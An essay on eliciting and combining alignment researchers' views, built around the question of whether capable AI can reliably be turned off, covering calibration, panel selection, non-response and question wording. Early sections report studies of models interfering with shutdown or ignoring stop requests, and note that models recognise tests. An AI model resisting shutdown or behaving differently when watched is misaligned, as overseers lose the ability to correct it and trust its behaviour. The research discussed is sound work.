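# Eliciting and combining alignment researchers' views on unsettled technical questions

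## Why alignment researchers' disagreements are hard to measure

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities, on a question that data and models cannot yet answer. Volcanologists, climate scientists and food-safety agencies use it when a decision has to come before the science is complete. Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it should not be used as a cheap replacement for research.

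Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field disagree, often widely, about technical questions that affect how far anyone should trust such systems. A government or laboratory that has to act before these questions are settled has good reason to ask what the researchers think and how confident they are. The running example here is their dispute over whether people can count on being able to turn off a highly capable AI system.

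### The shutdown question

The case for doubt starts from the fact that a system cannot pursue a goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Staying on helps with nearly any task, so whatever its builders made it for, a system that plans well enough may find a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct. Many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

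The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the idea into a theorem, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has orderly preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), plans ahead, and cares about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. Under those conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) infers from Thornley's work that patience and the ability to tell good options from bad, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere.

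Other researchers start from a different kind of agent. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it gives a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Proposing the plan and waiting is worth 6, because a human who judges well lets the good plan through and switches the robot off before the bad one, for a value of zero. So the robot keeps its off switch. The advantage shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain about its plan, and it can turn negative if the human judges badly. (A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.)

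Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent has received no request to stop. A request suggests that somebody has seen something going wrong, and an agent that gives human wishes any real weight would take that into account. A system may also have many goals at once, and a catastrophe would set most of them back. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also objects, arguing that randomly selected desires only produce biases towards things like self-preservation and don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) disputes that criticism but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not yet enough to make a prediction.

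These results are compatible because they describe different agents. Much of the current dispute is about which kind of agent training will produce.

Experiments do not always settle these disagreements. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a more innocent explanation, based on an earlier version of the same test in which a shutdown notice interrupts a series of maths problems. When the prompt warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 episodes. The figure rose to 100% when the prompt made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths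 and explained how to carry it out. It remained at 100% when the prompt also said that the shutdown would wipe the model and make way for a newer one.

The team attributed this to unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. A reader commented on the post that the model had still worked out that staying on was useful, and for now gave obeying a higher priority. One of the investigators disagreed, arguing that the goal of finishing one particular task explained all the data, but the results fit both views.

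A newer and broader test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents in the middle of a job and gave the agents a signature check to confirm that the request came from their real operator. It ran 63,000 such trials on seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of software tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Without the signature check, the failure rate for one model, Fable 5, rose from 0% to 23% on Terminal-Bench 2.

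These figures are useful for understanding present systems, but they do little to settle the original question, because both sides can accept them. Someone who expects resistance can answer that today's models have little to gain by resisting and little chance of success, while a sceptic can see a nuisance that clear instructions mostly fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

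Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure and whether their findings would carry over to real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is not a probability but a label for evidence that leans one way and has serious weaknesses. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. They argue that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a study that scores high on this, because a fully realistic test would give a dangerous system a real opportunity to cause harm.

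### Words, facts and untestable arguments

Some of the disagreement about shutdown is over definitions. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wanted a system that tolerates correction, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures and keeps itself correctable as it changes. Thornley's narrower version requires the system to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad considers only circumstances in which the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A system that ignores a stop request in order to finish editing a spreadsheet fails Thornley's definition but might still meet Thorstad's. Thorstad expects critics of the shutdown argument to grant that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. The dispute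 is over whether they will resist in the catastrophic ones, which the survey item "advanced AI will resist shutdown" would not measure.

Measurements have the same problem. Google DeepMind counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure, while Palisade Research, which devised the original test, counted only successful sabotage. In 18.5% of the non-compliant answers that Biyani and colleagues collected from developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing. Whether that is resistance depends on the definition, so forecasting skill can't settle it. When respondents interpret a question differently, the average of their answers doesn't correspond to any one interpretation.

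Researchers can also disagree over facts that will become known. For example, two well-informed people may give very different forecasts today of the share of verified shutdown requests that the leading model of December 2027 will disobey on Terminal-Bench 2, under the same protocol. Once somebody runs the test, it will be clear whose forecast was closer. These disagreements are the easiest to handle, and they let a study's organisers check how good each expert's probabilities are, but they may be only loosely related to the question the decision-maker cares about.

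Some arguments may never be tested directly. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar conclude that a system is likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to instil any set of rewards that fits the training data. Thorstad thinks this assumption is badly wrong, because current systems apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones. For example, a model that would decline to steal a garden snake will very probably decline to steal an albino one. Evidence about today's models is relevant, but a defender of the result can always say that far more capable systems will generalise differently.

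The claim that future systems would resist "without substantial intervention" is hard to test because it concerns a world in which developers do nothing, which is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also point out that in the most severe scenarios, people might be unable to detect the incident or recover from it, so a forecast of such an event may never be scored.

Most actual disputes mix all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces expert disagreement about loss of control to differing views of future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Two researchers might both give a 10% probability that a system will defeat an attempt to turn it off, but for different reasons. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the system could do it and a 50% chance that it would try if it could, while the other puts these chances at 50% and 20%.

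### Credence, quantile, calibration and spread

Verbal answers are a poor record of any of these views. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* stresses that words alone are inadequate for expressing uncertainty. Two people can both say "likely" when one means 55% and the other 95%. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" does not produce a probability either. Field (2025) used such a scale in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to ask 111 AI experts about turning AI off.

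A credence is the probability a person assigns to a statement being true. For example, a researcher might have a credence of 0.7 that the leading model of December 2027 will obey at least 95% of verified shutdown requests on Terminal-Bench 2. That researcher should be about equally willing to take either side of a bet on it at odds of seven to three.

One number is not enough to describe an expert's view of an uncertain quantity, so elicitors usually ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the expert puts a stated share of probability. The same researcher might give 0.2% as the 5th percentile for the rate of disobedience itself, 2% as the 50th and 15% as the 95th. The researcher would then be assigning a 5% chance to a true rate below 0.2%, a 50% chance to one below 2%, and a 5% chance to one above 15%.

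Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated person gives a credence of 0.7 to each of a hundred statements, about seventy of them will be true. When experts give quantiles, the true value should fall between their 5th and 95th percentiles about nine times in ten, so an expert whose ranges contain the true value on only ten of twenty questions is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured across many questions whose answers become known, so it can't be measured for claims that never resolve.

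Spread is how far apart different experts' answers are, which is separate from how uncertain each expert is. It can be large when every expert is sure and zero when every expert is very unsure. Suppose ten researchers each estimate the probability that a highly capable system would reliably let people turn it off. If all ten answer 0.5, each is as uncertain as possible and the spread is zero. If five answer 0.05 and five answer 0.95, each is nearly certain and the spread is very large. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second, five of the researchers are badly wrong and nobody yet knows which five.

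*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also warns that experts asked how well they know a quantity may instead report how much it varies from case to case. For example, in the tests by Biyani and colleagues on Terminal-Bench 2, rates ranged from 0% to 11.7% across the seven models. An expert asked for a range for the average rate might give those two numbers, although the average in that sample, 3.6%, is known far more precisely.

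### Three procedures and what they assume

Simple averaging, also called equal weighting, takes the mean of the experts' probabilities or distributions. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that a crowd's average was more accurate than its members' separate estimates. The method works best if the experts' errors partly cancel, and it makes most sense if the organisers have no reliable way to tell which experts are better.

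Calibration-weighted pooling also averages the experts' judgements, but weights each expert by their performance on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn and the experts do not know. In its best-known form, Roger Cooke's Classical Model, an expert who performs poorly can get a weight of zero. The assumption is that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the target question, the unsettled one the study is meant to inform.

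Delphi, which *We're only in it for the knowledge?* counts among the first formal elicitation methods, surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The organisers have to assume that participants hold information or arguments the others lack, and that those who change their answers do so because of the reasons they read and not to join the majority.

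On the shutdown question, each assumption looks doubtful. Errors will not cancel if most of the panel has been influenced by the same few papers. Someone who forecasts test results well may have no special insight into how training affects a system far more advanced than today's. After a decade of public argument, specialists may learn little new from each other in a Delphi round. McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to combine expert predictions and no established theory for combining them, so the choice of method has to rest on track records and on how the answer will be used.

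### What a decision-maker might want

Some purposes do not justify much effort. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, accepts a structured group discussion when a rough judgement is enough to show that the uncertainty could not change the decision. It advises more formal methods when the uncertainty could change the decision.

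A laboratory deciding how much to spend on an independent hardware cut-off may want a single probability to weigh against the cost. To produce one, the organisers need to write one precisely worded target question and fix a rule for combining the answers before they see any.

A regulator drafting rules that have to work in several possible futures may be better off with a record of who believes what, and at which step of the argument they disagree. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, argues that large differences between experts can reveal separate schools of thought, and that it may be best to leave their judgements uncombined and work out what follows from each. As the two researchers at 10% show, a study that produces such a record has to ask about capability and behaviour separately, and recruit people for the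 range of their views.

A funder choosing which experiments to pay for can use a list of the evidence that would change researchers' minds. To make one, the organisers look for cruxes, which are sub-questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main question. They can ask each researcher for a second credence in reliable shutdown, assuming that tests in 2028 find more capable models disobeying more often, even after verifying the request. If one researcher's credence would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and another's from 0.3 to 0.28, the experiment would be far more informative for the first researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that looked for cruxes among 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century.

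One study can serve more than one of these aims, but serving one usually makes it less useful for another. A Delphi round that brings participants' views closer together may improve the single probability but obscure how their views differed. A panel recruited for its disagreements is good for finding cruxes, but its average is a poor summary of the field because the organisers chose the mix of opinions.

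## Choosing whom to ask, and what AI surveys found

The choice of panel can move a group's average answer about shutting down AI from near neutral to strong disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and estimates the response rate at 10%. The 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On that statement, academics averaged 2.93 and people in industry 2.71, both a little below neutral, while safety researchers averaged 1.29.

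Academics made up two thirds of the respondents, so the overall mean of 2.76 mostly reflects their views. Weighting academics and safety researchers equally would lower the mean to 2.11.

Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. But every mean given for the group is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The gap is still fairly robust, since an eighth person answering "strongly agree" would have raised the mean only to 1.75. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Seven people can't represent alignment researchers in general, especially if they learned the arguments in the same place.

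The gap between the groups also depends on the statement. Safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and industry 3.36 on whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. These averages are fairly close, whereas the groups were far apart on whether people could always switch the system off.

### Who counts as an expert

Field found that people who thought others overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can turn them off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. People with the opposite perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field based the two clusters on correlations between answers, counting any of 0.25 or more,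 so many respondents may hold a mixture of the two perspectives.

The tool perspective was more common among people who knew less about alignment research. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Giving respondents a short passage to read barely changed their answers, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of either explanation.

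This makes it hard to define expertise without also selecting for opinion. Organisers who require knowledge of the alignment literature will get many people who found it convincing enough to keep reading, while those who require machine-learning publications will get many who have never encountered the main argument. The safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar than the other groups with some of the harder machine-learning concepts on Field's list.

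The largest surveys define experts by their publications. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Their median probability for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was about 5%, as cited by AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Field notes that roughly 40% of those authors gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%. AI Impacts had used only two of the six venues in 2022. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the exact choice of venues seems to matter little when surveying published AI researchers.

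In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides the diversity of their concerns. Their own survey, which ran in June and July 2024, invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints and produced 4,260 usable responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, behind concerns including malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

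O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, but it doesn't contradict the 5% from AI Impacts. A researcher can give extinction a probability of 10% and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the biggest worry. The categories are also narrow. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and adding them would bring the total to about 10%, minus any overlap. Answers to the open question reveal a lot about what researchers would like governments to work on, but they don't measure researchers' credence in any claim.

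The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws on a wider group than published AI researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. To find the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, they used citations, top-rated conference papers, contributions to leading models and jobs at prominent policy institutes. They also recruited 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

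The four professions' forecasts differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry also gave similar answers on shutdown, and only the safety researchers differed. Both results suggest that an expert's profession matters less than which arguments about AI they have absorbed. LEAP can't test this directly because it has no separate category for alignment researchers.

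*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030. The probability is 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For the period up to 2030, the probabilities are 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

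### Invitations and schools of thought

People who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Nine answers of 70% or more helped pull the mean so far above the median.

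The same attendees gave a median of 2033 for when there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 a few months later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Some of these differences arise because the surveys asked different questions. The Summit defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. LEAP excluded physical work but required AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every other occupation. It also asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The Summit counted a world in which people survive but permanently lose control as a catastrophe, while LEAP did not. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a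 significant chance of disempowerment. The panels probably do disagree, but we can't tell by how much until they answer the same question.

A reader of the Summit results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one group's ideas, given them memos by that group's central figures, polled them, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

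The organisers replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who take it seriously, and their write-up had already warned that the sample was self-selected. They thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, many people had considered the questions long before, and many had probably answered before reading anything. This reasonably answers the complaint about memos but does little to address the concern about who attended.

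Another reader pointed out that several schools of thought take existential risk seriously but disagree about most other things. Examples included people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. The reader suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school, and expected the Summit to get a middling score.

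Selection can also make a field look more united than it is. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers, so few of them attend a meeting like this. All 59 respondents' dates for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2027 and 2045. A decision-maker who took that as the full range of informed opinion would be badly misled.

The polls run by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. CaML works to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings. In its *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 named researchers and a larger group of online volunteers rated statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement was that work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. The researchers' mean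 rating was +1.2 and the volunteers' was −1.2.

A commenter counted about seven panellists who worked mainly on animal welfare, digital sentience or extreme suffering, and doubted that half the core researchers in alignment did. CaML agreed that the criticism was fair and offered to put the warning at the top of the post. The choice of panel may explain most of the result on that statement.

The effect of the choice of panel is less clear for a more technical statement, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Among the volunteers, 84% agreed, while the panel's mean was close to neutral at +0.4. Some panellists said the answer depended on specifics, and one thought reasonable precautions in training would prevent the problem. The panellists may see more conditions on the answer because they know more, or these 14 may just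 happen to be less worried. Complaints about vague wording make both groups' answers harder to interpret.

For the shutdown question, organisers can guard against this by listing positions before names. They would want people who think capable agents resist shutdown by default, people who think training will usually produce compliance, people who run shutdown experiments, and engineers who train large models and may have no settled view. They can then recruit a few of the best-informed people from each group and report the groups' answers both separately and together.

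Asking panellists to recommend others is convenient, and LEAP added 172 invitees this way. Invitees had to meet set criteria, such as a minimum number of citations, but criteria like these test prominence and do not stop panellists from recommending people who think as they do. An organiser could ask each panellist to name a well-informed person who disagrees with them.

### Who doesn't answer

A well-chosen list of invitees can still produce a lopsided panel if some kinds of people are more likely to reply. The UCL survey reports a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% of the invited authors finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3% after removing those who had not clicked to give consent.

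Inviting more people does not correct for non-response. The error from non-response is the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between the respondents' average and the average the others would have given. If 5% of a field answers with a mean credence of 0.6 in reliable shutdown, and the other 95% would have said 0.7, the true mean is 0.695. The survey is then off by 0.095, whether it has 40 respondents or 4,000. With a 38% response rate and the same difference, the error would be 0.062.

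Surveys of small fields can reach response rates like that. Rob Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies, or 38%. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, far more than Field or CaML reached. Because the field is small, a study of alignment researchers can start with a list of perhaps a hundred people and follow up with each one individually.

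Paying respondents may increase the response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes experimenting with different payment amounts for this purpose, whereas the UCL team offered no payment. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys, which took a median of 44 minutes each in the first three rounds. Even so, only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on its main lists, about 7%, completed a survey, and the number of experts taking part fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

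LEAP has a good record of how its respondents differ from the people it invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it has funded much work on AI risk. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

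To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, adjusting for one characteristic after another until the weighted sample resembles the list of invitees on all of them. If ties to effective altruism were the only characteristic adjusted for, respondents with such ties would each get a weight of 0.5 (14 divided by 28) and the others about 1.19 (86 divided by 72).

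The reweighting made no meaningful difference to LEAP's overall results. Halving the weight of a quarter of the sample doesn't move an average very far, even when that quarter disagrees strongly with the rest. For example, if the quarter with ties to effective altruism gave a mean credence of 0.4 in reliable shutdown and the others gave 0.7, the reweighting would raise the overall mean from 0.62 to 0.66.

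Raking also assumes that the people who answered are typical of their group. The laboratory employees who found time for a monthly survey represent those who did not, and if the busiest employees, or those under the strictest confidentiality rules, think differently, weighting will not reveal it. LEAP counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as affiliated with effective altruism, so in a study of alignment researchers nearly everyone would fall into one category. The organisers of such a study would need to weight by something that varies within the field, such as employer, type of research or public position on the question.

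The same issue arises when comparing surveys over time. In the UCL survey from mid-2024, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents.

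LEAP can separate the two explanations because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Nine months later, the experts who answered both times had raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, a small change of mind that can't be due to a change in who answered.

### Shared sources and the size of the panel

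Murphy and colleagues note that averaging works best when judgements are independent and unbiased. Alignment researchers often share papers, programmes and employers, so they probably share some errors too.

If every expert's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent experts and a hundred to 3.3. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33 in this example, however many people the organisers recruit. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment researchers, but after the first ten or so people, adding someone with a different background is likely to help more than adding another colleague of those already asked.

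Organisers can, with little effort, collect information about how experts' views depend on one another by asking each expert which papers, courses and people most shaped their view, and noting who has worked with whom. If eight panellists cite the same theorem as their main reason, organisers should report this and show how the result changes when those eight are counted as one response. Limiting the number of people from any one laboratory or fellowship also helps, and would have been useful in Field's survey.

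Experts can influence each other during the study too. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) posted the first CaML poll on a public forum, where anyone could answer and argue in the comments. One participant in CaML's July round reported substantially changing an answer after learning from a comment that the question meant something else. The clarification was useful, but people who voted before it appeared had answered a different question. Collecting private answers first, as CaML did with its panel, avoids some of this influence.

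The number of people needed depends on what the organisers want to find out. For an average, the usual guide is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. It describes the error from chance alone, as if the panel were a random sample. The Summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so with 59 people the standard error is about 3 points, which is small compared with the gaps between panels. For CaML's panel of 14 on s-risks, the standard deviation was 3.2 and the standard error is about 0.86. A 95% interval around the mean of +1.2 runs from roughly −0.6 to +3, so the panel's apparent agreement could easily be chance. (CaML's 1,444 public votes are also fewer than they sound, because they are spread over 15 statements, about 96 votes each.)

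Comparisons between groups need enough people in each group. Field's survey had 111 respondents, which is respectable for a survey of this kind, but only seven were safety researchers, too few to compare with other groups.

If the aim is to record the range of views, the risk is missing one entirely. When a tenth of a field holds some position, a random panel of 15 has about a 21% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a random panel of 30 has about a 4% chance. Organisers who already know about the position can avoid this by inviting someone who holds it.

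## Writing the questions and recording each expert's answer

A question is ready for a panel if someone who knew all the facts, including future ones, could answer it without asking what it meant. "Is shutdown safe?" fails this test because that person would still have to ask which systems the question covers, who is trying to turn them off, and whether a system that stops a minute late counts as safe.

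*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* puts clear questions ahead of choosing experts or combining their opinions, because respondents must all be answering the same question. The *Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of advice on structured expert elicitation, lists five sources that call for clear, well-defined questions and seven that call for questions in the terms experts normally use. These two recommendations can conflict in alignment research, where different researchers use common terms such as "aligned" to mean different things.

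### What an agreement scale leaves out

The polls that CaML ran in 2026 (Brazilek and colleagues) show how unclear wording can affect answers, because respondents could object in public and the organisers answered them. One statement in the June round was "Partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection". Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One respondent said that "partially aligned" had no meaning here, and the organisers replied that this person should choose full disagreement. Another leaned towards agreeing because they thought the world would probably survive the arrival of such AI. The organisers had meant to ask whether an AI that shares most human values would later change its values.

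A second statement was that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The organisers confirmed that "disagree" covered both the belief that later training is sufficient and the belief that the field needs an entirely new approach. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and someone who thinks current methods are hopeless could therefore give the same answer.

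Respondents also disputed the word "will", which several statements used to predict an outcome. One objected that "will" is not "could". The organisers explained that full agreement meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not". If the scale runs evenly from impossible to certain, 30% disagreement is a credence of 0.35. The instructions for the July round instead equated the percentage of agreement with credence, which would make "30% agree" a credence of 0.3, even though it lies on the agreeing side of neutral. A single mark on the scale also couldn't record both opinions of another respondent, who felt that even maximum agreement understated how bad one outcome would be but thought "will" overstated its probability.

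In July, the volunteers were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspected that people who agreed were comparing the community's attention to the issue with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing it with ordinary opinion. Two people could agree on who works on what and still choose opposite ends of the scale. CaML also acknowledged that it could not distinguish unsure respondents from those with a well-informed view in the middle.

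Field's statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs" has a similar weakness. Because it says "always", people who think shutdown would work 99% of the time should disagree with it, as should people who think shutdown would never work.

The polls are still useful despite these problems. One commenter wanted statements precise enough for a public forecasting site, but accepted that fewer people would then answer. CaML's main aim was to start a discussion, and its July round drew more than 100 comments, a few of which showed how people had interpreted the wording. A study of alignment researchers could use a poll like this as a pilot, then rewrite every term that people had interpreted differently.

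A smaller pilot may be enough. AI Impacts has test respondents take its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. Doing the same for questions about shutdown, with four or five people from different schools of thought, would probably expose the worst ambiguities in an afternoon.

### Three questions about shutdown

No single question can be quick to check, relevant to far more capable systems and close to the theoretical dispute all at once, so it is better to write one question for each purpose and keep the answers separate.

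The first is about a test result: "When a named team repeats the *ShutdownMod* test on Terminal-Bench 2 in November 2027, in what percentage of trials will the leading model fail to comply with a verified request to stop?" In the notes, the question writer would name the public ranking that decides the leading model and the date on which it is read, and would require the 2026 protocol and a minimum number of trials. Any choice other than stopping would count as a failure, including an offer to stop later. The question would be cancelled if nobody runs the test by the end of 2027.

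The organisers would know within a year whose forecast was closest, and nobody could excuse a poor forecast by redefining compliance. An early result can also show that a panel's longer-range forecasts are likely to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP forecasts for the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Without the 2026 forecast, the 2030 forecast might have seemed reasonable for longer. The institute cautions that the problems change and that scores on later sets may be lower, so a question like this must name the exact set.

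Fast progress can also make an answer out of date while the survey is still open. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts forecast the length, in human working time, of the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts who answered before then did not have this result, so organisers should record the date of every answer.

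The test question has the same weakness as today's shutdown experiments, because a panel could forecast the result perfectly and still know little about far more capable systems.

The conditional question deals directly with those systems: "Suppose that an AI system meeting LEAP's definition of AGI is on sale by the end of 2035. What is the probability that, within a year of its release, its developer or a government testing body will confirm that it acted to keep itself running for more than an hour after an authorised operator ordered it to shut down?" LEAP's comparison with a top-10% professional covers at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour.

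This removes disagreement about timing as a reason for different answers. A researcher who expects AGI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2070 can both answer the same question.

However, the organisers may never be able to score the question. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a lower chance by 2035. Since the question will probably lapse, a careless answer is unlikely to hurt the expert's score.

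Experts may also imagine different routes to the same condition. One may picture AGI arriving in 2030 during a race between companies, and another in 2035 after a breakthrough in safety research. Organisers can specify the safety measures in use, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely and less useful to a decision-maker who doesn't know which scenario is coming. The word "confirm" makes the question scorable but excludes incidents that a developer hides or that nobody notices, so an expert's answer should be lower than their credence that such an incident will happen.

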